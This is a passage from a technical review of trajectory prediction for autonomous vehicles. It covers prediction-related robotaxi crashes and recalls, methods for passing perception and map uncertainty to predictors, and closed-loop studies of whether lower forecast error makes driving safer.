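Cruise argued that its software had chosen the lesser of two risks, and the police considered the other driver most at fault. NHTSA said the software could "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path" or react too little to a sudden change (quoted by Euronews, 2022). Both accounts can be true, since the other driver broke the rules and a predictor has to allow for drivers who do. Cruise suspended such left turns, then updated the software in its 80 vehicles, which improved prediction in similar conditions, among other things.

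### The Zoox crash of 2025

The clearest official reference to prediction since 2025 concerns a crash involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox vehicle collided with a car in Las Vegas, causing no injuries. The car had edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. *Amazon's Zoox Recalls Robotaxis After Software-Linked Crash* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the robotaxi predicted the car would keep going, and slowed and steered accordingly.

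Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) gives the cause as an "inaccurately confident prediction", so the predictor both chose the wrong outcome and gave the other one too little weight. Suppose 70% of drivers who edge out in this way keep going and 30% stop. A predictor that gives a 99% probability that the driver will keep going is right about which outcome is more likely, but it leads the planner to treat stopping as 30 times rarer than it is.

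Zoox found through simulation that the fault could cause a collision only above 40 mph. The company does not explain why, but stopping distance may be part of the reason. Braking at 7 m/s², a vehicle needs 13 m to stop from 30 mph and 23 m from 40 mph, so it has more chance to correct a wrong forecast at lower speeds. Zoox first kept its driverless vehicles off faster roads, then updated all 270 affected vehicles by 17 April.

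A separate recall shows the opposite risk. In April 2024, a motorcycle hit a Zoox test vehicle from behind in San Francisco after the software, as Zoox put it, "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and braked too hard. Zoox does not say whether the error was in detecting the motorcycle or in forecasting its path. Either way, the crash shows that Uber had reason to worry about false alarms, though a silent one-second delay was a dangerous response.

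### Cases that officials have not tied to prediction

NHTSA opened an investigation of the self-driving company Avride in May 2026 after 16 crashes. Videos of the crashes show Avride's vehicles changing lanes into other vehicles and failing to slow for vehicles entering their lane. A wrong forecast could explain some of these crashes, but so could a missed detection or a bad plan. NHTSA's opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2026), refers to insufficient "competence" and excessive "assertiveness", not to prediction. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) attributes the problem to inaccurate sideways manoeuvres made "with high confidence", and its remedy restricts the vehicle's own lane changes.

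NHTSA also began investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school. Its opening notice, *ODI Resume* (2026), records one injury but gives no cause. Several other recent recalls concern different faults. For example, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars entering motorway construction zones, and Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers cars failing to detect heavy smoke.

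### A common pattern and a thin public record

In all five events tied to prediction, the software had detected the other road user but relied on a wrong assumption about how they would move. In at least three, evidence available before the crash contradicted the assumption: the woman in Tempe was moving sideways, the bus was slowing, and the car in the turning lane was going too fast to turn.

Uber's predictor wrongly forecast that the woman would move along a lane, and Cruise's that a car in a turning lane would turn. Both errors came from predicting that people would follow the map, so common measures of map compliance, such as an off-road check, would not have revealed them.

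No one can tell from public data how often wrong forecasts lead to crashes. Cruise reported one such crash in 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. Statistically, a single crash in that many turns is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 22,000 to one in five million. The figure also leaves out wrong forecasts that did no harm, which are probably far more common and would be better evidence of how well the predictor works.

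Crash forms provide little of the missing information. The form that Waymo completes for California's Department of Motor Vehicles has boxes for the weather, each vehicle's movement before the collision and other associated factors, but none of these boxes records what the software had predicted.

Recall reports contain more, but they exist only when a company files one, and the company writes the account. Cruise filed its 2022 report after NHTSA suggested a recall notice as the way to make the facts public. Cruise's two reports and Waymo's leave the cause field blank. None of the recall reports on the four later events includes the candidate paths, their probabilities or a timeline like the one for Tempe. Outside researchers therefore cannot replay those crashes to check whether a different predictor would have avoided them.

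## Can a predictor take account of how unsure perception is?

Suppose perception gives a 70% probability that an agent at the kerb is a cyclist and a 30% probability that it is a pedestrian. In that position, a cyclist would have a 5% chance of crossing in front of the ego vehicle and a pedestrian a 50% chance. A predictor that receives only the likelier type forecasts a 5% chance of crossing. Weighing both types gives:

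0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 50% = 18.5%

A planner that slows down for any chance above 10% would carry on in the first case and slow down in the second. In general, with x for the agent's past and c for the scene:

p(path | x, c) = Σₖ p(type k) · p(path | x, c, type k)

Detectors usually already compute a probability for each agent type, but most systems pass only the most likely type to the predictor. Mappers can supply similar estimates for lanes, and trackers for positions. So far, the measured benefits of using this uncertainty are clearer for maps than for agent types.

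### Types that switch

Ivanovic and colleagues measured how often the perception system changed its classification of an agent in Lyft's recordings from Palo Alto. The most likely type changed at least once for 2.1% of agents. Most of these changes were to or from "unknown", but 14,500 agents switched between known types. In one case, the system reclassified a car in the middle of a junction, about 20 m from the ego vehicle, as a pedestrian. In another, it reclassified a pedestrian waiting to cross, less than 10 m away, as a car. At Tempe, the predictor repeatedly lost the woman's tracking history because of switches like these.

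Smoothing the labels by taking the majority type over half a second fixed only 1% to 3% of the switches, because the wrong types usually lasted longer than that. A longer window would fix more errors but would also delay correct changes.

The probabilities in the Lyft data gave little warning of these errors, because the system was almost always nearly certain of an agent's type, even when that type then changed. Ivanovic and colleagues measured uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is 0 for complete certainty, 0.61 for a 70/30 split and 2.40 for an even split between eleven types. The average was 0.00 for cars and 0.09 for cyclists.

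### Type probabilities as an input

Ivanovic and colleagues released their Tokyo dataset to study less certain perception. Its 1,637 ten-second scenes include the raw, unsmoothed probabilities that a working perception system assigned to eleven agent types. The average entropy of these probabilities was 1.10 for cars and 1.60 for bicycles.

Their 2021 predictor, HAICU, keeps most of Trajectron++'s design but uses one network for all agent types. For each past moment, it combines the type probabilities of an agent and its neighbours with their positions, velocities and accelerations. With eleven types, this gives 17 numbers per agent. HAICU links any two agents within a set distance, because it has no definite types to determine the kind of link.

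HAICU learns from examples what a given mix of probabilities implies about motion, instead of calculating the weighted sum at the start of this section. Ivanovic and colleagues' design with a shared encoder and separate outputs calculates that sum. The table gives errors in Tokyo after three seconds. The last column is the plain average of the published errors for cars, large vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles.

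| Predictor | Published overall error | Average over the five known types |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ (likeliest type, separate networks) | 1.52 m | 1.19 m |
| Weighted sum of separate outputs | 1.64 m | 1.37 m |
| HAICU given only the likeliest type | 1.41 m | 1.18 m |
| HAICU with all probabilities | 1.35 m | 1.21 m |

In the published results, HAICU's error was 11% lower than Trajectron++'s. About two thirds of that gain remained when HAICU received only the most likely agent type, so that part came from sharing one network between types. The type probabilities contributed the remaining 6 cm. They also significantly improved the score that measures how much probability the forecast gave to the true path.

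The case for using probabilities looks much weaker when the results are broken down by agent type. The overall figures match an average that gives equal weight to six categories, including an "unknown" category that has only about 200 agents, or 0.1% of the data. Over the five known types, HAICU did slightly worse with all the probabilities than with only the most likely type. Using all the probabilities reduced the error for bicycles (1.13 m against 1.23 m) but increased it for motorcycles (0.98 m against 0.86 m) and pedestrians (1.24 m against 1.18 m).

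The gain therefore seems to come from the unknown agents. Yet the perception system classified these agents as "unknown" with near certainty (average entropy 0.05), so the full probabilities provided almost no information beyond the most likely type. With so few agents, the gain could easily be due to chance.

HAICU behaves as intended in individual cases, but a benefit across ordinary traffic remains unproven. For one Tokyo vehicle with an entropy of 2.06, HAICU's predicted final position was 3.9 m more accurate than those of Trajectron++ and the version that uses only the most likely agent type. The forecast also widened gradually as the researchers moved an agent's type probabilities towards an even split.

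*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared HAICU with Trajectron++ again on the Tokyo data, scoring the best of five forecasts. After three seconds, the final error was 1.36 m for HAICU and 1.54 m for Trajectron++. After eight seconds, the errors were 11.8 m and 12.3 m, each with a standard error of about 0.9 m. A constant-velocity forecast was 12.2 m off. The comparison left out the version that uses only the most likely agent type, so it cannot separate the effect of the probabilities from that of the shared network.

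### A spread for every lane point

An online mapper normally outputs each lane line as a list of points, and the predictor treats those points as exact. *Producing and Leveraging Online Map Uncertainty in Trajectory Prediction* introduced a way to pass on the mapper's doubts in 2024. For each coordinate of a point, the mapper estimates a position μ and a spread b, which together describe a Laplace distribution, a peaked curve with long tails. If the true coordinate is v, training minimises:

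log(2b) + |v − μ|/b

If the mapper's errors average 50 cm, this loss is lowest at b = 50 cm. A smaller b increases the penalty for each error, and a larger b increases the first term. Training therefore pushes the spread towards the average error.

The predictor then takes as input the point's position, the two spreads and the probabilities that the point belongs to a road edge, a lane divider or a crossing. The spreads were larger far from the cameras and behind parked vehicles, and for crossings they were larger at night. A predictor can learn to rely less on points with large spreads.

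The tests combined four versions of online mappers with two predictors, HiVT and DenseTNT. For HiVT, adding the uncertainty cut the miss rate by 7% to 15% with every mapper. Its average error fell by 2% to 4%, or at most 1.6 cm. DenseTNT's results were mixed. With one mapper its average error rose by 4%, and with another its miss rate rose from 15.2% to 15.9%.

Zhang and colleagues found that the spreads reduced HiVT's average error when the ego vehicle's motion changed, such as at the start of a bend. They compared how much the vehicle turned in the previous two seconds with how much it turned in the next two. In the 52% of cases where the two hardly differed, the spreads raised the average error by 2 mm. A likely explanation is that the predictor depends on the map only when the vehicle's past motion is no longer a good guide to what it will do next.

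Zhang and colleagues' system therefore makes one forecast with the spreads and one without, and a small network weights them. The forecast without spreads got an average weight of 0.82 in steady driving and 0.37 otherwise. The system also records whether a point's errors along the two axes are correlated. In their own runs with DenseTNT, the 2024 method raised the final error with three of the four mappers, while the new system lowered it with all four.

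### Errors that move a whole line

Position errors at neighbouring points on a lane line are usually in the same direction. For example, an error in the vehicle's estimated heading swings the whole line to one side. Estimating the spread of each point's error separately does not capture this correlation.

Suppose two points lie 2 m apart along a lane, and each has a sideways error with a standard deviation of 30 cm. If the errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 42 cm, enough to turn that piece of lane by 12°. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, the difference has a standard deviation of only 9 cm, enough to turn it by less than 3°. The lane's position is equally uncertain in both cases, but its direction, which matters a great deal for a forecast, is fairly clear in the second.

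Gogoi, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Matters*, published in March, model these links with a covariance matrix, a table of how every coordinate of a line varies with every other:

Σ = D + κLLᵀ

D holds the independent error of each coordinate, and L describes up to 24 ways the line can move or bend as a whole. For a line with 100 coordinates, D and L together have 2,500 entries, compared with 10,000 in a full matrix. Training the full matrix directly was unstable, so the researchers start with κ = 0, which lets the mapper learn independent errors first, and then raise κ gradually. The predictor takes each point's entries in D and L as input. It also uses the mapper's confidence that a line exists to strengthen or weaken that line's features.

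The other design from March 2026 estimates uncertainty from the disagreement between two output networks, or heads. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction*, attach the heads to different depths of the image network. Each head estimates the position and type of every line. The difference between their position estimates gives one measure of uncertainty, and the squared difference between their type probabilities gives another.

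If both heads give a 70% probability that a line is a road edge, the average is 70% and the disagreement is zero. If one gives 90% and the other 50%, the average is still 70%, but the disagreement is 0.4², or 0.16. A single probability cannot distinguish these cases. However, both heads use the same images, so they can agree and both be wrong.

The table compares the designs on nuScenes. All the results are for HiVT with the mapper that estimates lane centrelines, and for three-second forecasts from annotated past tracks.

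| Map given to HiVT | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, no uncertainty | 0.379 m | 0.782 m | 8.5% |
| Separate spread for each coordinate (2024) | 0.373 m | 0.749 m | 7.3% |
| Linked axes and weighted forecasts (2025) | 0.366 m | 0.740 m | 7.2% |
| Disagreement between two heads (2026) | 0.343 m | 0.676 m | 5.7% |
| Linked errors along each line (2026) | 0.342 m | 0.665 m | 5.6% |
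| Surveyed | 0.336 m | 0.653 m | 5.4% |

The two 2026 designs do nearly as well as the surveyed map, and the difference between them is too small to favour either. Not all of the improvement can be credited to a better account of uncertainty. Gogoi and colleagues trained their mappers for 45 passes over the data, while the result without uncertainty matches one published in 2024 after a shorter run. Their mapper also drew more accurate maps.

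One of their comparisons partly separates the effects. With a different mapper and independent spreads, HiVT's miss rate was 9.0%. Changing how HiVT used the mapper's confidence lowered this to 8.0%, and modelling linked errors as well lowered it to 6.5%, though the second reduction also includes the effect of a better map.

DenseTNT again improved less consistently. Sun and colleagues cut its average error by 9% to 13% compared with the 2024 method, but its miss rate rose from 39.1% to 42.3% with one mapper and from 23.6% to 24.2% with another. With a third mapper, using position disagreement alone raised the miss rate from 35.0% to 42.9%, while using type disagreement alone lowered it slightly. More information about uncertainty doesn't always improve a forecast, so each predictor needs to be tested separately.

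### Uncertain positions and identities

Because position errors grow over the forecast period, a predictor should widen its forecast when its input is less certain. If each of the last two positions has an independent error with standard deviation σ, a constant-velocity forecast n steps ahead has a standard deviation of:

σ · √((n + 1)² + n²)

With σ = 5 cm and twelve steps, this is 88 cm.

*Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* (2021) found that giving a learned predictor the variance of each position as an extra input is not enough, because the usual training method hinders the predictor from carrying that uncertainty through to its output. This is probably because ordinary training scores only the recorded path and never directly requires a less certain input to produce a wider forecast. The paper introduces a training loss that takes the input uncertainty into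 account, with little effect on accuracy.

Identity errors need a different calculation, because the tracker may know exactly where two people are without knowing which of them it was following. Da Silva Martins and colleagues combine both kinds of doubt with the law of total variance:

total variance = average variance within each match + variance between the matches

Suppose a tracker gives a 60% probability that a pedestrian is at point A and 40% at point B, 1 m away, with a standard deviation of 10 cm around each point. The variance around each point is 0.1² = 0.01 m², and the variance between the points is 0.6 × 0.4 × 1² = 0.24 m². The total is 0.25 m², a standard deviation of 50 cm, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about which point is the pedestrian's.

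The method passes the result to the predictor as one average position with one spread. In this example, the average is a point where nobody is standing, 40 cm from A and 60 cm from B. The predictor receives a measure of how doubtful the track is, but no indication that there are two distinct possibilities. Separate forecasts from A and B would preserve that information but would require more computation each time the identity is in doubt.

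### When the probabilities are wrong

All these methods depend on calibration, which means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, 70% of the agents that a detector rates as 70% likely to be cyclists should be cyclists. If an overconfident detector gives the agent at the kerb a 98% probability of being a cyclist when 70% would be right, the weighted sum falls from 18.5% to 5.9%, which is hardly better than ignoring the possibility that the agent is a pedestrian. The Lyft probabilities would often have this effect.

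The Tokyo probabilities may instead be underconfident. On separate annotated data from the same region, the classifier's first choice was right 96.8% of the time. With that accuracy, calibrated probabilities for eleven types could have an average entropy of at most about 0.22, far below the 1.10 for cars. Unless the recorded scenes were much harder to classify than the annotated ones, the probabilities understated how often the classifier was right.

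A learned predictor can partly compensate for this. If agents that the detector rated 70% likely to be cyclists were nearly always cyclists in the training data, HAICU can learn to treat 70% as near certainty, while the explicit sum uses the 70% unchanged. But this correction works only while the detector keeps making the same kind of error. A software update or heavy rain could change how often agents rated 70% are actually cyclists, so engineers should recheck the predictor whenever they replace the detector.

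An overall check can also miss problems with rare types. A detector could be right about 70% of the agents it gives a 70% probability, but only 40% of the scooter riders among them.

Map uncertainty is harder to check, because each estimated line must first be matched to a real one. The 2024 paper left calibration to later work for this reason. Gogoi and colleagues show one line whose estimated uncertainty grows with its error, which is encouraging, but one example is weak evidence about other roads. The disagreement measure of Sun and colleagues is not a probability, so a predictor has to learn from examples what a value of 0.16 implies.

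### Agents that perception missed

Type probabilities and position spreads describe tracks. If perception never detects a cyclist behind a van, the cyclist has no track, so none of the methods above can represent them. This gap is serious because missed vehicles probably caused much of the performance loss when researchers replaced curated tracks with real ones.

Passing weak detections to the predictor would help in some cases. For example, a detector would discard a cyclist whose score of 0.3 falls just below its threshold. If the score is calibrated and a cyclist there has a 50% chance of crossing, the predictor could instead report a 15% chance that a cyclist will cross. However, it would also make more forecasts for agents that do not exist.

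The planner has to allow for agents that leave no trace in the sensor data. *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a racing vehicle that slows down when its image classifier is uncertain about the layout of the road ahead. This method does not require the agent to be tracked, and a road vehicle could respond to a blind spot in the same way. But it works only if the system reports some uncertainty, so the vehicle will not slow down if its detector is highly confident that the road is clear.

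### Needless braking

Even a perfectly calibrated forecast leads to false alarms. If the chance of crossing is 18.5%, a vehicle that brakes every time will do so unnecessarily in more than four cases out of five. That may be acceptable if the vehicle only slows slightly, but not if it makes an emergency stop with traffic close behind.

Forecasts that are too wide make this worse. Shah and colleagues use a planner that keeps the ego vehicle clear of an area that contains the other vehicle with a chosen probability P. If the forecast position has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the planner has to allow for an error of up to:

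r = σ · √(−2 ln(1 − P))

For P = 95%, r is 2.45σ. If two cars, each 1.8 m wide, are side by side in lanes whose centres are 3.5 m apart, the gap between them is 1.7 m. With σ = 0.5 m, the planner needs 1.2 m and the ego vehicle can carry on. With σ = 1 m, it needs 2.4 m, so the ego vehicle has to brake or move over, even though the other driver is staying in lane.

In one of Shah and colleagues' simulated scenes, the ego vehicle swerved sharply in response to poorly calibrated forecasts from Trajectron++, but stayed smoothly in its lane with forecasts from HAICU. If the scene comes from nuPlan, the benchmark for their driving tests, the type probabilities cannot explain the difference, because nuPlan contains no uncertainty about agent types. HAICU's shared network is a more likely cause.

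It helps to keep possibilities separate instead of merging them into one wide forecast. The agent at the kerb could have one candidate path that crosses and another that does not, each with its own probability. Shah and colleagues' planner chooses one immediate action for all candidate futures and a separate continuation for each, so a vehicle could slow slightly now and brake harder only if the person steps out. However, the planner applies the same safety margin to every candidate, whatever its probability, so even a very unlikely crossing can slow the vehicle down.

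## Do better forecasts make a vehicle safer?

Forecasting other people's movements can prevent collisions, but published tests do not show that further lowering a good predictor's displacement error makes a vehicle safer. In the clearest recent experiment, the choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of predictor.

Most of the errors quoted so far come from open-loop tests, which compare a forecast with a recording. In these tests, a bad forecast doesn't change how the vehicle drives. In a closed-loop test, a planner uses the forecasts to drive a simulated or real vehicle, and each decision affects what the predictor forecasts next. Ideally the other agents also react to the vehicle, but some tests only replay their recorded motion.

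### A lower error and a worse decision

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and a pedestrian 40 m ahead is walking towards its lane at 1.4 m/s. In four seconds, both will reach the same point in the middle of the lane. Two predictors forecast the person's position at one-second steps:

- Forecast A has the person walk for two seconds and then stop at the kerb, 2.8 m from the middle of the lane. The errors are 0, 0, 1.4 and 2.8 m, so the ADE is 1.05 m.
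- Forecast B has the person cross at the right moment, but 3 m too close to the ego vehicle. The error is 3 m at every step, so the ADE is also 3 m.

Forecast A also has the lower FDE, but a vehicle whose planner relies on it keeps driving and hits the pedestrian. With forecast B, the vehicle brakes gently and stops 3 m earlier than necessary.

Average errors also weight all agents equally, including those that cannot affect the plan, such as a car driving away behind the ego vehicle. Even when an agent is close, the planner may make the same choice whichever forecast it gets.

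Wang (2026), in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, measured how often this happens. The predictor gives six futures for the whole scene, each pairing a path for the ego vehicle with movements for the other agents. In one future, for example, the ego vehicle might go first while a crossing car yields. Wang took five of these pairs and recombined the ego paths with the other agents' movements in every possible way. This left each agent's own forecasts and probabilities unchanged, so all the usual accuracy scores stayed the same.

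The planner then chose among possible paths in 1,400 Argoverse 2 scenes. When it strongly favoured futures that matched the path it was considering, the recombination changed the relative costs of its options in 88% of cases but changed its choice in only 8%. With a weaker preference, the choice changed in 3%. Forecasts with identical accuracy scores therefore usually led to the same choice, but not always. The test was offline and did not show which version led to better choices.

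A recording also cannot show how people would have responded if the ego vehicle had acted differently. A pedestrian who stayed at the kerb in the recording might step out if the vehicle slowed down. Once agents react, the recording no longer provides a true future to compare forecasts with. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) compares planners given learned forecasts, perfect forecasts or none. Its reactive tests therefore use a driver model to generate the "perfect" forecasts.

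### The 2023 experiment

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight predictors in a simulator where pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles react to the ego vehicle. The predictors ranged from constant velocity to LaneGCN and HiVT, which both use the map. Each predictor was run in 50 scenarios per experiment, with two planners. The simpler planner, RVO, chooses a speed that avoids the forecast paths, while DESPOT evaluates many possible futures before choosing an action.

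The driving score averaged speed, smoothness and safety. Because DESPOT rarely caused collisions, the study measured safety by how seldom the vehicle came within 1 m of another agent rather than by counting collisions.

ADE measured on recordings from the same simulator had no significant correlation with the driving score. With DESPOT, the vehicle even tended to drive better when it used less accurate predictors. Tran and colleagues then measured ADE while the vehicle was driving with each predictor, and found a much stronger correlation. Their figures imply correlations of about −0.77 with RVO and −0.51 with DESPOT, where −1 would mean a perfect linear relationship between lower error and better driving. These values are rough because there were only eight predictors, but they suggest that accuracy matters when it is measured in the situations the vehicle itself creates.

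The predictor's speed also mattered. The table gives driving scores with DESPOT in real time and with the simulation slowed to a thirtieth of real-time speed.

| Predictor | Time per forecast | Score in real time | Score when slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.742 |
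| Nearest neighbours | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.692 |

DESPOT needs forecasts for many possible futures, so a slow predictor leaves it time for only a few. A long delay also makes the forecast out of date, as a delay in perception does. Neither map-based predictor beat constant velocity, even with the extra time.

### Swapping predictors in 2025

Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, ran a similar comparison with newer predictors and counted collisions. They chose 50 scenes in which the ego vehicle and another agent would reach the same place within three seconds of each other, all from nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded driving. One of the two planners uses only the most likely forecast for each agent. The other, a contingency planner like the one Shah and colleagues used, prepares a separate continuation for each candidate future.

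The "mini" predictors have 50% to 86% fewer parameters than the originals. The table shows collisions in 50 scenes, converted from the published percentages.

| Predictor | minADE while driving | Collisions, likeliest forecast only | Collisions, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True futures | 0 m | 6 | 1 |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 6 | 4 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 8 | 1 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 7 | 3 |
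| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 m | 5 | 2 |
| Autobot | 1.07 m | 7 | 4 |
| Autobot-Mini | 1.18 m | 7 | 2 |
| Motion equations only | 2.93 m (one path), 1.52 m (six) | 9 | 2 |

The first planner collided in six scenes even when given the true futures, so better forecasts could not have prevented those collisions. Across all eight rows, switching to the contingency planner reduced collisions from 55 to 19. The learned predictors differed much less, by at most three collisions with either planner, which is too few to rank them.

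Forecasts that jump from one moment to the next can also cause trouble. Autobot's forecasts changed the most, and its two versions had the lowest overall driving scores with the planner that follows a single forecast. Bouzidi and colleagues think the jumps force this planner to keep revising its plan. Tran and colleagues had found only a weak link between forecast consistency and driving performance, perhaps because their planners handled changes differently.

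The 2025 test replayed the other agents' recorded motion, so it left out their reactions to the vehicle, which had a large effect in the 2023 study. It also took the agents' tracks from the dataset rather than from a running perception system.

In a larger study, *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) used one planner in 9,059 nuScenes scenarios and compared forecast error with driving performance scene by scene. Lower ADE went with slightly worse driving, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.40 between error and driving score. The scenes probably explain this more than the predictors do, since slow traffic is easy to forecast and also holds up the ego vehicle. ADE had almost no correlation with collisions.

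Complete driving systems show a similar mismatch when researchers score the ego vehicle's own planned path. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found no significant correlation between displacement error and driving score across seven systems. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), plans from runs that ended in a collision were typically 1.2 m from the human driver's path, while plans from completed runs were typically 2.0 m from it. These are plans rather than forecasts of other agents, but displacement error fails in both cases because closeness to a recorded path does not show whether a path is safe to drive.

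### Robots among pedestrians

Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, tested a real robot among one to three people in a 3.6 × 4.5 m space. Replacing constant-velocity forecasts with those of a neural network, S-GAN, made no measurable difference to safety or travel time. When people walked cooperatively, the network's average displacement error (ADE) was 0.26 m with 20 samples, compared with 0.39 m for constant velocity. But the 20-sample figure appears to count only the best sample. With a single sample, the network's error was 0.36 m, and it did worse than constant velocity when people walked aggressively or changed direction. The network may therefore have given the robot forecasts little better than constant velocity.

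*Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026) found that adding constant-velocity forecasts to a robot steered by the social force model had only a marginal effect on some measures and no significant effect on others. Accounting for the time left before a collision helped significantly.

In *Multi-Transmotion* (2024), adding a learned predictor to a simulated robot's social force controller cut the robot's collision rate from 1.93% to 0.39% and slightly shortened its journeys. The experiment compared a learned forecast with no forecast, so it does not show that a more accurate predictor would have helped further.

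Joint forecasts may be useful in ways that displacement error does not measure. In *SICNav-Diffusion* (2025), the predictor that forecast people's paths jointly gave the best navigation, although its forecasts were not consistently the most accurate.

### Removing the scene context

No published closed-loop test appears to count crashes after removing the map, the obstacles or the agent types from a predictor while keeping the planner fixed. ECAM, for example, halves the number of collisions with obstacles in forecast trajectories, but its effect on real collisions is unknown.

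The nearest equivalent to a test of context is the bottom row of Bouzidi and colleagues' table, where the predictor uses motion equations and ignores the scene. With the simpler planner, this predictor had the most collisions, but with the contingency planner it was as safe as several learned ones. Because it also differs from the learned predictors in every other respect, the result does not isolate the value of context.

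Other tests change the inputs of a whole driving system:

- In *Goal-Based Vision-Language Driving* (2025), removing the surveyed map lowered the success rate by 7%.
- *MP3* (2021) gave its planner a true map in place of an estimated one. The vehicle then always followed its route, but the distance driven per collision suggested that leaving the route was sometimes the easier way to avoid a crash.
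- *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) introduced perception faults in simulation. Faults in recognising objects raised the odds of an accident about fourfold. If 10% of runs had ended in an accident without the fault, about 31% would have done so with it.
- *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) removed all surrounding vehicles, which should have made driving easier. Performance got worse, which suggests that the learned driving policies partly relied on other vehicles for irrelevant cues.

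A system may also make little use of information it receives. *MAP* (2025) reports that switching off the outputs of several modules in an existing driving system barely reduced its performance.

A direct test would train one predictor with and without each kind of context, then run every version with the same planner among agents that react to the vehicle. To distinguish a 4% collision rate from a 2% one reliably, researchers would need about 1,100 independent scenes for each version, far more than the 50 used in 2025.

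### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

Planning-aware metrics give more weight to errors that could change what the ego vehicle does. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (2021) proposed learning a planning cost C from recorded human driving and measuring how much C changes when the forecast for each agent moves slightly. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) extended the idea to detection. A simple version is:

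weighted error = Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = ‖∂C/∂ŷᵢ‖

where eᵢ is the error for agent i and ŷᵢ is its forecast path.

Suppose one predictor is off by 0.2 m for each of three cars driving away and by 2 m for a cyclist ahead, while a second is off by 1 m for all four. The first has the lower unweighted average error, at 0.65 m against 1 m. If each car has a weight of 0.02 and the cyclist 0.94, the first predictor's average error rises to 1.89 m and the second's stays at 1 m, so the second is more accurate by the weighted measure.

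Weights of this kind can still miss a serious error. In forecast A, the pedestrian stands well clear of the lane, so moving the predicted position by a few centimetres hardly changes the planning cost. If the metric calculates the weight at that position, it gives the missed crossing almost no weight.

Regret avoids this problem by comparing the consequences of decisions:

regret = C(chosen plan, true future) − min C(any available plan, true future)

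Wang used a measure of this kind, with a weight of 100 for a collision and 1 each for progress and comfort. With these weights, forecast A would have a regret of roughly 100 and forecast B a regret close to zero. But the calculation requires the agents' true futures. In Wang's data, only 73% of the required positions were available, and the recorded agents could not react to a different plan.

Da and colleagues instead reward predictors for covering more possibilities in dangerous scenes:

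score = P · spread − (1 − P) · ADE

P is the estimated probability that the scene is critical, and the spread is based on the area that the candidate paths cover. This score correlated with driving performance at 0.18 to 0.27, which is better than ADE but still weak. The score also doesn't depend on whether the extra paths are plausible, so a predictor could raise it by including some paths that go through walls.

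### Missed conflicts and false ones

*MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) distinguishes perception errors that make a situation look more dangerous than it is from those that make it look less dangerous, and counts only those that change the planner's safety decision. The same distinction applies to forecasts. Predicting a false conflict causes needless braking, while missing a real one may cause a crash.

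If p is the probability of a conflict, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of braking needlessly, braking is worthwhile when:

p · M > (1 − p) · F, or p > F/(F + M)

If missing a conflict is 100 times as harmful as braking needlessly, the vehicle should brake whenever the probability of a conflict is above about 1%. If a lorry close behind increases the harm of needless braking tenfold, the threshold rises to about 9%.

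The harm from a false conflict depends heavily on how hard the vehicle brakes. Suppose another car is following at the same speed of 13 m/s, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 7 m/s². If the ego vehicle also brakes at 7 m/s², the following car needs a gap of about 20 m to avoid a collision. If the ego vehicle slows at 2 m/s², about 3 m is enough. A forecast can therefore justify gentle braking at a much lower level of certainty than an emergency stop requires. Uber's system delayed braking for one second to limit false alarms, and gentler braking during that second might have helped.

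Caution has drawbacks even when there is no crash. In Bouzidi and colleagues' test, the contingency planner drove 11% slower on average than the simpler planner, and less smoothly. The test probably understates the harm from false conflicts, because it counts only collisions for which the ego vehicle is at fault, which would normally exclude a car hitting it from behind.

Combining safety and progress in one score can hide this trade-off. Under one set of rules for Bench2Drive, a simulated driving benchmark, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score for a route by 0.5, and each penalty for driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7. Two slow-driving penalties therefore lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does. Reporting collisions, hard braking and progress separately is more informative. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) partly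 does this, giving collision rates and displacement errors separately for every half-second of the path.

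## What must a safety case show about a predictor fed by perception?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by test results, analyses and records, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its claims are statements that could turn out to be false, such as "the vehicle stops for people who cross at night". The argument gives the reasons why the evidence supports the claims, along with any assumptions. Engineers split each broad claim into narrower ones until they can test each one.

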